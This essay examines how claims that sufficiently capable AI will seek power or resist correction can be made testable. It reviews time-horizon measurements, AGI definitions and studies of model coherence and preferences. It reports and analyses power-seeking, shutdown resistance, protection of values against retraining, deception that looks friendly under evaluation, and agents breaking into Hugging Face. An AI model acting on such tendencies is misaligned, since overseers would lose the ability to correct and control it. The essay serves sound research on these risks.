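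P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the system succeeds half the time, and β is how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and β is 1, the system has a 50% chance of succeeding at a 40-hour task, an 80% chance at a 10-hour task and a 20% chance at a 160-hour task. A claimant who names a time horizon therefore has to name a success rate too, because "40 hours at 50%" and "10 hours at 80%" describe the same system. The hours measure the length of the task, not the time the system takes, which is usually much shorter.

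The newest measurements come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, a length that doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued, systems would go from 40 hours to 200 in a little over eight months, so the claimant in the example would not have long to wait. But growth may not continue at that pace. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from earlier in 2026, gave the same rate, about tenfold a year, but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027.

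The scale has several weaknesses. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects time horizons on all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. The tasks are also self-contained, and a computer can check whether a model has succeeded. When METR added work that calls for judgement, models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

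Long tasks are hard to calibrate because few people have time to attempt them. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks. Corrections to the analysis also matter more now that models succeed at most of the older tasks. One that METR (2026) described in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty about the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. A system with a measured horizon of 200 hours might then have a true horizon anywhere from 87 to 460 hours. A careful claimant would leave a margin, for example by counting only systems that measure 460 hours or more as clearly above a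 200-hour level.

Equal steps on the scale aren't equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a problem for claims that X becomes more common by a given amount with each tenfold increase. It matters less for a named-level claim, which only requires the scale to rank systems correctly.

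The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is broader. It combines results from many benchmarks by giving each benchmark a difficulty and each model a capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it. Epoch can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests. The units are arbitrary, since Epoch set the scale by putting two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at 130 and 150. According to Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has set a record of 174.

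An index of this kind can hide gaps in a model's abilities. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top the index.

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison with time horizons in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Converting the best index score on 1 September into a time horizon gives 26.7 hours at 80% success. OpenAI's own estimate, based on research work inside the company, is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter, and Google's is about 9 minutes. Naam concludes that the charts are wrong, but they may be right about tidy benchmark tasks and a poor guide to messy ones. Either way, "200 hours" is not a definite level until the claimant specifies the kind of task.

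### Levels described in words

Most people who name a level use a term rather than a number, and the most common term is AGI. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) thinks it stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT turned out to be clearly general but in most ways not at a human level. She notes that people use the term to predict that everything will change once we have AGI. Such a threshold claim isn't much use if people can't agree whether we have already passed the threshold.

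*If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists many alternatives. One of them, Allan Dafoe's "Advanced AI", refers to systems "substantially more capable (and dangerous) than existing (2018) systems". Dafoe meant this only as a rough pointer, but anyone who used it as a definition to argue that Advanced AI would be dangerous would be assuming their conclusion.

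Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, defines a series of levels of AGI. A t-AGI beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t to do each task. A one-second AGI would recognise objects and judge whether sentences are grammatical, a one-hour AGI would sit exams and diagnose patients, and a one-month AGI would found start-ups and make scientific discoveries. Ngo thought that the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs, were close to being one-minute AGIs, and were a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs.

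This is a much higher standard than METR's. A system that completes half of all week-long software tasks isn't a one-week AGI unless it also beats most experts at most other week-long cognitive work. Ngo extends the scale with (t, n)-AGIs, which beat any group of n people working together for time t. He usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a (one year, eight billion)-AGI, a system that could outdo all of humanity working together for a year.

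One commenter doubted that tasks should be grouped by how long they take a person. Summarising a 10,000-page book and designing a new kind of laser sensor might each take a month, but the commenter expected language models to manage the first soon and the second never. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once. But he made a prediction that researchers can check, which is that AI would master them closer together in time than people who don't use his framework would expect.

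Ngo's framework provides a scale and levels, and he added dated forecasts, each of which he thought more likely than not. For example, he forecast that neural networks would do better than most peer reviewers by the end of 2025. Nearly all the forecasts are about what systems would be able to do. The closest he came to predicting behaviour was his forecast that AI systems working on a complex task in a shared environment would cooperate without any training in groups.

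The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took more care over the step from ability to behaviour. His 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is about systems with three properties, which give them the name APS:

- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
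- Strategic awareness: those models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

A system could have all three properties and never seek power, just as a tax inspector can understand bribery without taking bribes. So Carlsmith's description doesn't contain his conclusion, which he argued for separately. He estimated a 65% chance that people would be able to build APS systems by 2070. If they could, and had strong incentives to do so, he estimated a 40% chance that systems that don't seek power in unintended ways would be much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do.

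Carlsmith also describes the bad outcome definitely enough for people to detect it, since it requires deployed systems to seek power in ways that together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. But he gives no test for "reasonable accuracy", so two people could disagree about whether a given system has strategic awareness. His percentages are also estimates of how history will go, which happens only once, rather than of how often a system will do something in repeated trials.

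### Long tasks and wanting

In a 2023 post, Nate Soares argued that the ability to carry out long tasks goes together with "wanting", a word he used only to describe behaviour. A system wants an outcome, in this sense, if it keeps steering towards it whatever gets in the way. MIRI's *The Problem* repeats the argument. People who notice that ChatGPT doesn't seem to pursue goals also tend to notice that it is bad at large engineering projects and at writing long series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing. MIRI thinks these observations are connected, because a long project in a surprising world needs both the skill to get round obstacles and the persistence to keep trying.

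This is a tendency claim with a scale, and the time horizon measures roughly the right thing. But MIRI also writes that solving problems over a long time horizon "is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". If so, the scale isn't independent of X. MIRI defines goal-oriented behaviour as persistently changing the world in ways that bring about a specific long-term outcome. Any system that finishes a month-long project in spite of setbacks has done that, at least for the length of the project, so no experiment could find a system that solves long-horizon problems without goal-oriented behaviour.

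MIRI makes the further, more worrying prediction that a highly capable AI that gets round technical obstacles will treat people who interfere with it as one more obstacle. That doesn't follow from the definition. A builder may finish a house despite floods, strikes and late deliveries, and still stop work when the client cancels the contract. Someone could test MIRI's prediction by giving a system both technical and human obstacles, such as a broken program and a request to stop, and comparing its responses.

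MIRI writes that unwanted resistance may be only a nuisance while an AI is less intelligent than people, and an enormous problem once it is more intelligent, but it doesn't specify a level in hours. To name a level, MIRI would have to specify how often a system with, say, a 200-hour horizon will carry on after a request to stop. In one year, models' horizons have already grown from about five hours to about a working week, so the tendency claim should have consequences for systems that exist now.

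### Better than you can see

On Arbital, Yudkowsky defines a level of ability that depends on who is judging. An agent is efficient relative to you, in some field, if you can't predict its mistakes. You can't tell whether its estimates are too high or too low, and you can't think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it chooses. The chess program Stockfish is efficient relative to nearly everyone, because even when one of its moves looks bad, you would be unwise to bet that your own suggestion is better. It may not be efficient relative to a stronger program.

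The definition's advantage is that you can apply it without knowing how intelligent anything can be. You write down the move you think is better, play it out from the same position and keep a record of how often you were right.

Applying this idea of efficiency to resources creates a problem. Suppose you can see that the route-planning system would find shorter routes if it used the ninety extra computers. If it leaves them alone, you have thought of a strategy that would serve its goal better, so the system is not efficient relative to you. It is therefore true by definition that every agent that is efficient relative to you takes extra resources whenever you can see that they would help.

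A claimant can fix this by judging the system's efficiency on a different task, such as planning routes with ten computers and no way to reach more, and then seeing what it does when it can reach the others. But Yudkowsky's definition applies to one field at a time, and being unbeatable in one field doesn't guarantee anything about how the system will do in another.

### Able to do it

AI developers have published levels of their own in safety frameworks, which commit them to stronger precautions once their models pass certain thresholds. MIRI quotes one that Anthropic has associated with its fourth safety level, for an AI that is "unambiguously capable of replicating, accumulating resources, and avoiding being shut down". These are close to the behaviours that instrumental convergence predicts, but the threshold requires only that an AI be able to do these things and leaves open whether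 it would.

Testing whether a system can do something requires a different experiment from testing whether it would. To test whether a system can copy itself to another computer, examiners tell it to do so and see whether it succeeds. To test whether it would, they give it a task for which a copy would be useful, along with the means to make one, and don't mention copying. A system could succeed every time in the first test and never try to copy itself in the second.

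Developers have good reasons to write their thresholds in terms of ability. A person with bad intentions can supply the motive that a system lacks, and a company that waits to see what a system will do may act too late. But a framework is not evidence that systems above its thresholds will misbehave.

Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay about AI risk, shows how much such an argument leaves out when it covers only ability. The essay assumes a system whose makers gave it the goal of making the Earth uninhabitable. It argues that speed, a perfect memory and better planning could make this system dangerous in the right mix, even without advanced nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement or superhuman powers of manipulation. The system would also need the right surroundings, since it could do very little from a data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle. The essay is careful about opportunity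 and about which abilities matter, but it assumes the harmful goal, so it doesn't support any claim about what most systems with those abilities would do.

Other thresholds in the frameworks aren't about the behaviour of any single system. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes one from the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up is plausibly due to AI doing research work. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thought the company had already met it.

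She relied on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that progress on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index had been about twice as fast over the previous year as in the year before. METR also concluded that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. But Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. So outsiders can't fully check whether a company has passed its own threshold, even when the scale and the factor of two were written down in advance. A claimant who wants to be held to a level should choose a scale on which other people can check the results.

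### A gold medal in mathematics

Yudkowsky and Christiano once committed to forecasts about a specific achievement, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Christiano (2022) recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold under the usual time limits, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

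Christiano also said beforehand how the result would change his views. If an AI won gold, he would raise his probability that AI would transform the world by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden leap in AI from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would also give Yudkowsky one bit of credit for having assigned the event twice the probability (log₂(16/8) = 1). If no AI won gold, Christiano would get about an eighth of a bit (log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13).

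In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard on that year's problems. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, said the model had worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet. A prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, resolved to yes with Christiano's agreement. Even this careful forecast had needed clarifying, because both men had sometimes referred to the end of 2025 and sometimes to an AI built before the contest.

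So Yudkowsky earned his bit, but it was about how fast AI would get better at mathematics. Nobody had predicted that a system able to win gold would, for example, resist being switched off in some fraction of trials, so the medal was no evidence for or against such a claim. Christiano had written in advance that the outcome would not bear much on "deep facts about intelligence", partly because he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods of proving theorems. They had also looked for something that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano didn't, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve in time. After the result, one commenter admitted to losing track of which views of AI had led to the disagreement.

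It was still a fair test of both forecasters. A claim about behaviour could take the same form, with the medal as the level and a separate description of what systems at that level would do.

### What it costs to name a level

A claimant who names 200 hours as the threshold can't move it to 2,000 after a failure without making a new claim. The claimant has also made no prediction about systems below 200 hours. Whether a model with a 5-hour horizon tries to get extra computing power or behaves perfectly, the result neither confirms nor refutes the claim. The claimant also can't cite the claim as a reason to distrust a product already on sale. Writers who want to warn about present systems as well need a second claim, such as a tendency claim with rates for lower levels, and they have to accept the evidence against that one too.

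These burdens give people an incentive to stay vague, but there are better reasons for not naming a level. Abilities are uneven, and MIRI expects weak AI systems to show a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills. There may also be several routes to X. Suppose X is taking extra computing power, and every system that can do it does. A system can succeed either by hacking, if it scores 70 or more on a hacking test, or by talking someone into handing the power over, if it scores 80 or more on a persuasion test. A system that scores 75 for hacking and 5 for persuasion then does X with an average of 40, while one that scores 65 for hacking and 75 for persuasion doesn't do X with an average of 70. So no average score separates the systems that do X from those that don't.

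But a claimant can still name an average of 75 as the level in this example. A system that falls short on both tests scores below 70 on one and below 80 on the other, so its average is below 75. Every system that averages 75 or more therefore does X. Having several routes to X makes it harder to say where X starts, but a claimant may still be able to name a level above which X is certain. The claimant could also drop the average and name the two scores instead.

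Someone might also refuse to name a level because people will misuse the number. If an expert names 200 hours, a company may treat a system at 190 as safe, although the expert never said so. And an expert who has no idea where the threshold lies may feel that any figure would be made up.

For someone in that position, a probability distribution is more honest than a single number or silence. Forecasters already use them for capabilities. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her January forecast of the longest 50% time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an error range from 5.3 to 66, and she already thought her forecast was much too conservative. Because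 she had given a range, readers could see how far off she was, and a result of 40 hours would count against her forecast less than one of 400.

A claimant can do the same for the threshold of a behaviour. She might give a 10% chance that X, as defined for the route-planning system, becomes reliable at or below 40 hours, 30% between 40 and 200 hours, 30% between 200 and 2,000 hours, and 10% above that, with the remaining 20% on its never becoming reliable. She then stands to lose something each time systems pass a level without doing X, as in the example with ten levels.

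She can also make predictions about systems that exist today. With a single threshold at 200 hours, she could have said nothing about a model at 40 hours. Now she can tell its developer that there is a 10% chance it will take the extra computers in most runs, and the developer can decide whether that risk justifies locking those computers.

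## Tests on existing AI systems

Anyone with access to more and less capable AI models can check whether a predicted behaviour becomes more common as capability increases. This comparison tests the tendency claim, and any named-level claim whose level some of the models have passed, but it can't refute the some-level reading. Researchers have made such comparisons for coherence, and the results of two well-known studies seem to conflict on whether it increases with capability.

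### Scattered errors and repeated errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether very capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a goal that nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" and making mistakes that serve no goal.

In 2023, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein published a survey comparing the intelligence of different entities with their coherence, meaning how well a single consistent goal explains what each one does. Four people listed 60 AI models, living things, famous humans and organisations. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and another six ranked it by coherence. Entities that ranked high for intelligence tended to rank low for coherence. However, the six people who ranked coherence disagreed widely, and opinions about animals and companies are weak evidence about machines.

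The 2026 paper replaces opinions with measurements. It uses a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a model answers the same question many times. Bias is the distance between its average answer and the right one, and variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average. The money-pump arguments use "coherence" differently, to mean that an agent's preferences are consistent with one another.

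For a multiple-choice question, we can write each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. If A is correct, the right list is (1, 0, 0, 0). Here are four made-up models that each answer such a question ten times:

| Answers in ten runs | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A once, B nine times | 1.62 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
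| A four times; B, C and D twice each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| A nine times, B once | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

In the last row, the average answer is (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0). Bias² is therefore (1 − 0.9)² + (0 − 0.1)², or 0.02. The nine A answers each differ from the average by 0.02 and the single B answer by 1.62, so the variance is (9 × 0.02 + 1.62) / 10, or 0.18. (The paper's main results use a logarithmic version of the measure, but the squared version gave similar results.)

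If a model only ever gives the right answer or one particular wrong answer, its error-incoherence on this measure equals its share of right answers. A model that gives the right answer, A, once in ten tries scores 0.1, and one that gives it nine times scores 0.9, though both have the same variance. A high score may mean only that the model usually gets the question right, so it doesn't show that the model's mistakes differ from one another.

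### Longer reasoning and larger models

The team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). All of these models date from 2025 and are far behind the best current ones. The models answered difficult science and general-knowledge questions, fixed software bugs, and answered questions about their own attitudes to things like being switched off. The team collected at least 30 answers to each question.

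The clearest finding is that error-incoherence was higher on questions the model reasoned about for longer. Long reasoning usually means a hard question, so the researchers also split the answers to each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer half was more incoherent, although both halves were about equally accurate. When they asked Sonnet 4 one question about being disconnected, it switched between the two possible answers on almost every run. They picked this example because it was one of the most variable.

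The results for larger models were mixed. The team sorted general-knowledge questions into groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their remaining errors were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

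In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Variance is also easier to remove than bias. Averaging ten of a model's answers cuts the variance to about a tenth but leaves the bias unchanged. This works for exam questions, but not for actions an agent has already taken, such as deleting a database.

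The results for larger models test a tendency claim, that errors become more consistent as capability rises, and they show no such general tendency. The finding about length compares tasks, not agents, so on its own it doesn't bear on any of the four readings of "sufficiently". It becomes relevant if people give stronger systems longer tasks, as they surely will. But a task that is long and hard for today's model may be easy for its successor, and on easy questions error-incoherence fell as models got larger. The experiments don't show which effect will be larger.

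### Is this what anyone meant by coherence?

A critic of the paper objected that its "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. By the paper's measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly incoherent even though it is rarely wrong, and a broken program that prints the same answer to every question would be perfectly coherent. Another commenter mentioned games in which the best strategy is to be unpredictable, such as rock-paper-scissors. A perfect player varies its moves on purpose, and the measure would count that as variance.

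Conversely, an agent can have completely incoherent preferences and an error-incoherence of 0. The fruit trader from the money-pump argument would be an example if it paid to go round the circle of apple, cherry and banana in exactly the same way every time, because its errors would not vary.

Sohl-Dickstein agreed about the broken program. But he thought we would be much better off with a model whose errors are mostly scatter, because any goal it pursued that nobody had trained into it would vary between copies and from moment to moment. He also denied that the paper ignores AI systems that secretly work towards their own ends, because such a system would keep producing the same unwanted outcome, which the measure counts as bias. In an exchange with another commenter, the critic suggested that a deceptive system might look friendly while people were measuring it.

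By the arithmetic in the table, a system that betrayed its users on one run in ten, in the same way each time, would score 0.9, the same as the model that answered A nine times and B once. Sohl-Dickstein's reply therefore works for a system that pursues its own ends on every run, but not for one that does so only occasionally.

The two also disagreed about the results for larger models. The critic thought the paper overemphasised the increases in incoherence, since Gemma 3 became less incoherent on four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions. Sohl-Dickstein answered that two of the three kinds of experiment linked intelligence to incoherence, but those two are the 2023 opinion survey and the experiment with the mathematical bowl. His more cautious conclusion, that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors less incoherent, fits the evidence better.

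He apologised for the paper's accompanying blog post, which the team had written in a hurry, and Hägele and colleagues revised it. The revised post uses the narrower term "error incoherence" and presents the results as one piece of evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained the AI to pursue. It also says that the method needs tasks with a definite right answer, which limits what it can reveal about hidden or open-ended goals.

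A second critic set the definition aside and argued that the experiments don't establish the conclusion about reasoning. Some questions may have only one answer that a short argument can make plausible, but several that a long argument can. Anyone, whether a language model or a student, would then give more varied answers after reasoning at length about such a question. Splitting the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half doesn't rule this out, because the longer half would be more varied under this explanation too. The correlation would still be real, but it would reflect a property of the questions rather than of the models.

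Whether the study counts against the older arguments depends on what "coherent" means in them. If it means avoiding losses by the agent's own standards, the study doesn't test their prediction, because it measures answers against the researchers' standards. If it means being able to carry out long plans, time horizons measure it more directly, and they have grown quickly.

One commenter found a prediction that the study does test. Some people who worry about AI expect training to produce a general skill at achieving goals before it produces the right goal. A system with that skill and the wrong goal should fail consistently, so its errors should be mostly bias. Scattered errors are some evidence against this theory, though the commenter called the evidence extremely weak about much more capable systems.

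Other defenders of the older arguments didn't think the results mattered. One wrote that their views didn't depend on how or when coherence appears, or in what kind of system, because a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would need to pursue long and complicated goals to get anything done. This is the some-level reading, and no result from 2025 models could refute it. Another accepted that some kinds of intelligence could grow without coherence, but said the industry now wants the kind that is equivalent to long-term coherence. If that kind of intelligence is equivalent to long-term coherence, no experiment could find a system that has one without the other.

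The 2023 survey had changed few minds either. One reader, whose estimate of the risk from AI varied between 0.1% and 10%, found the survey valuable but didn't change that estimate much. The reader pointed out that people sabotage themselves all the time and still control the fate of gorillas. Sohl-Dickstein trusts measured trends more than thought experiments, because trends in the errors of small language models have often continued in much larger ones. The critic thought the experiment with the mathematical bowl provided almost no evidence about superintelligence.

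### Parrots, property rights and other preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested a kind of coherence much closer to that in the money-pump argument. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. They asked about each pair several times and swapped the order of the options, since a model may favour whichever comes first.

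They then looked for circles like the fruit trader's in sets of three outcomes. A model that chose at random within each of the three pairs would produce a circle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible results are circles. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time, and weaker models more often. The researchers measured capability by accuracy on a general-knowledge test that had no questions about preferences, so the result isn't logically circular.

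They also fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Every outcome x has an average utility μ_x and a variance σ_x², which allows for noise, and the chance that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has an average utility of 2, y has an average of 1, and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives a probability of Φ(1), or about 84%, that the model chooses x. The formula predicted the choices of capable models better than those of weak ones.

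This claim about utility is not vacuous, because each outcome must keep the same utility whatever the model compares it with. That requirement prevents anyone from using Shah's recipe to make every choice count as optimal. A model that chose at random would fail the test.

Capable models also came closer to valuing gambles at their expected utility. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers call this utility maximisation. One reader objected that it shows only that two ways of asking about the same preferences give similar answers. That seems right, because the models only stated what they would do.

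These results support the tendency claim for coherence, at least for stated preferences over short descriptions. They don't contradict the *Hot Mess* study, since a person could compare 500 holidays without any circular preferences and still make scattered mistakes in a hard physics exam.

### Power, survival and new values

The same study comes close to testing instrumental convergence at different levels of capability. Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI, then checked whether models assigned higher utility to those with higher scores. For non-coercive power, the correlation was moderately positive and didn't rise or fall with capability. For coercive power, the correlation became strongly negative in more capable models, with a few exceptions. Models also moderately preferred outcomes in which AIs like themselves multiply, with a correlation above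 50% in some cases.

The result for coercive power is evidence against the tendency claim that more capable systems want more power, and the lack of a trend for other kinds of power doesn't support it either. But instrumental convergence is about power as a means to something else. Omohundro's chess robot disables its off switch so that it can keep playing chess, whereas a model comparing two sentences about power has no task that power would help with. Developers also train their models to reject coercion. A defender could call this training the explicit counteraction that Omohundro allowed for, but would need to have said beforehand how much training counts as counteraction.

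By contrast, the study's results on changing a model's values fit Bostrom's argument about keeping one's goals. Suppose a model slightly prefers a parrot to a kayak but strongly prefers a cure for malaria to a new car. The researchers would describe one future in which it has come to prefer the kayak and another in which it has come to prefer the car, and measure how much it values each. If it values the second future less, it is protecting the preference it holds more strongly. More capable models showed more of this pattern.

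Some of that trend may come from noise. A weak model that answers almost at random will show hardly any pattern, whatever its preferences, so the pattern would get clearer as answers became steadier even if the underlying aversion stayed the same. Mazeika and colleagues also say that their results don't show current models actively resisting changes to their values. The finding supports a tendency claim about what models say they would prefer, but leaves open what they would do during retraining.

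### Whether the preferences motivate anything

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences affect how models work. They first repeated the earlier procedure with seven models and got a similar result. The fitted rankings predicted about 94% of the choices not used to fit them.

The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. Under the instructions, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won, such as a policy or saving a certain number of lives. Each model wrote one version for an outcome it had ranked near the top and another for one it had ranked near the bottom. A panel of other language models compared the two versions without knowing which outcome went with which.

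If the preferences worked as incentives, the pieces written for the favoured outcome should have won clearly more than half the time. Over 8,400 pairs they won 51.2%, which is within the margin of error of 50%, so promising a favoured outcome gave no detectable improvement over promising nothing.

The models were not already doing their best, since their pieces won 76.8% of comparisons when the instructions simply urged them to do well. The promised outcomes also had some effect, because pieces written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons against pieces with no cause attached. That effect may come from training against harmful requests rather than from a preference about the outcomes.

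Zhou and Ackerman's result bears on the step in the coherence argument from having consistent preferences to acting on them. An agent whose ranking of outcomes doesn't affect its work has no reason to gather resources to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest. The result doesn't count against the finding that stronger models have more consistent preferences, because Zhou and Ackerman didn't compare stronger models with weaker ones. Their evidence is also limited to writing tasks. They cite an earlier study in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but didn't reliably predict how well they performed.

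It is also uncertain whether a model has a single set of preferences. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) distinguishes research that treats a model's values as stable from research that checks whether they change with the method of testing. The paper argues that the setting in which people deploy a model changes its preferences. If so, a preference ranking from a questionnaire may poorly predict what the same model will do as a programmer or an assistant.

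### Choosing a job and having to do it

Answering a questionnaire has no consequences for a model, so *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models work on whatever they chose. In one experiment the models chose which of two questions to answer, and in another which of two professional tasks to start. The models scored from 12 to 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks.

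On the questions, more capable models produced circles less often, with a correlation of −0.67 (the strongest possible negative correlation is −1). But some models strongly favoured the first or second option regardless of its content. The researchers had shuffled the options, so a model that always picks the first one produces circles about as often as one that chooses at random. Without the strongly biased models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and only −0.25 for professional tasks, a result that could easily be due to chance.

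Wang and colleagues prefer the figures that include every model, because choices that go in circles are incoherent whatever the cause. That is true, but the cause matters for prediction. If the trend in professional tasks comes mostly from weak models that always pick the option in the same position, it shows that stronger models read the options more carefully, not that they have a firmer ranking of jobs. The study therefore supports the tendency claim for coherence in choices between questions, but gives it little support in choices between jobs.

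The preferences don't look much like drives for power. More capable models were more averse to tedious work, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals, than to creative work of the same length, such as inventing metaphors. They also did more than weaker models when given "free time" with a computer and the internet. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. This is a tendency to do more rather than to acquire things, though the sessions lasted at most ten turns and offered little worth acquiring.

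### Low risk because of limited ability

The choices AI systems make in laboratory tests are very different from the behaviour that worries people most. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the Hugging Face platform. This shows that existing systems sometimes go far beyond what people intend, but a single incident can't establish a threshold or a trend.

Developers also publish their own assessments of what their models might do. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning aims that the developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought it was probably correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because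 of safeguards or successful training. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

This kind of reassurance doesn't carry over to stronger models. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model has a 5% chance of attempting something catastrophic and the attempt would have a 0.1% chance of succeeding. The risk is 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.005%. If a later model is just as likely to try but would succeed 20% of the time, the risk is 1%, which is 200 times higher.

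METR's conclusion is about what the models were *able* to do, so it differs from the familiar reply that a system wasn't intelligent enough, which explains why the system didn't *want* to do something. The conclusion neither supports nor undermines the claim that more capable models will seek power. Judging a stronger model would require evidence about its inclinations, and Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. If a review would probably have reached the same verdict whether or not the risk was higher, its verdict is weak evidence.

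Even the limits on capability were uncertain. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". The some-level reading allows for a sudden change in propensity, which a smooth trend would miss. If all the models so far have disliked coercive power, the next one probably will too, but the evidence gets weaker the more a new model differs from those researchers have tested. A developer who takes sudden change seriously has to test each new model's behaviour before giving it access to anything it could misuse.
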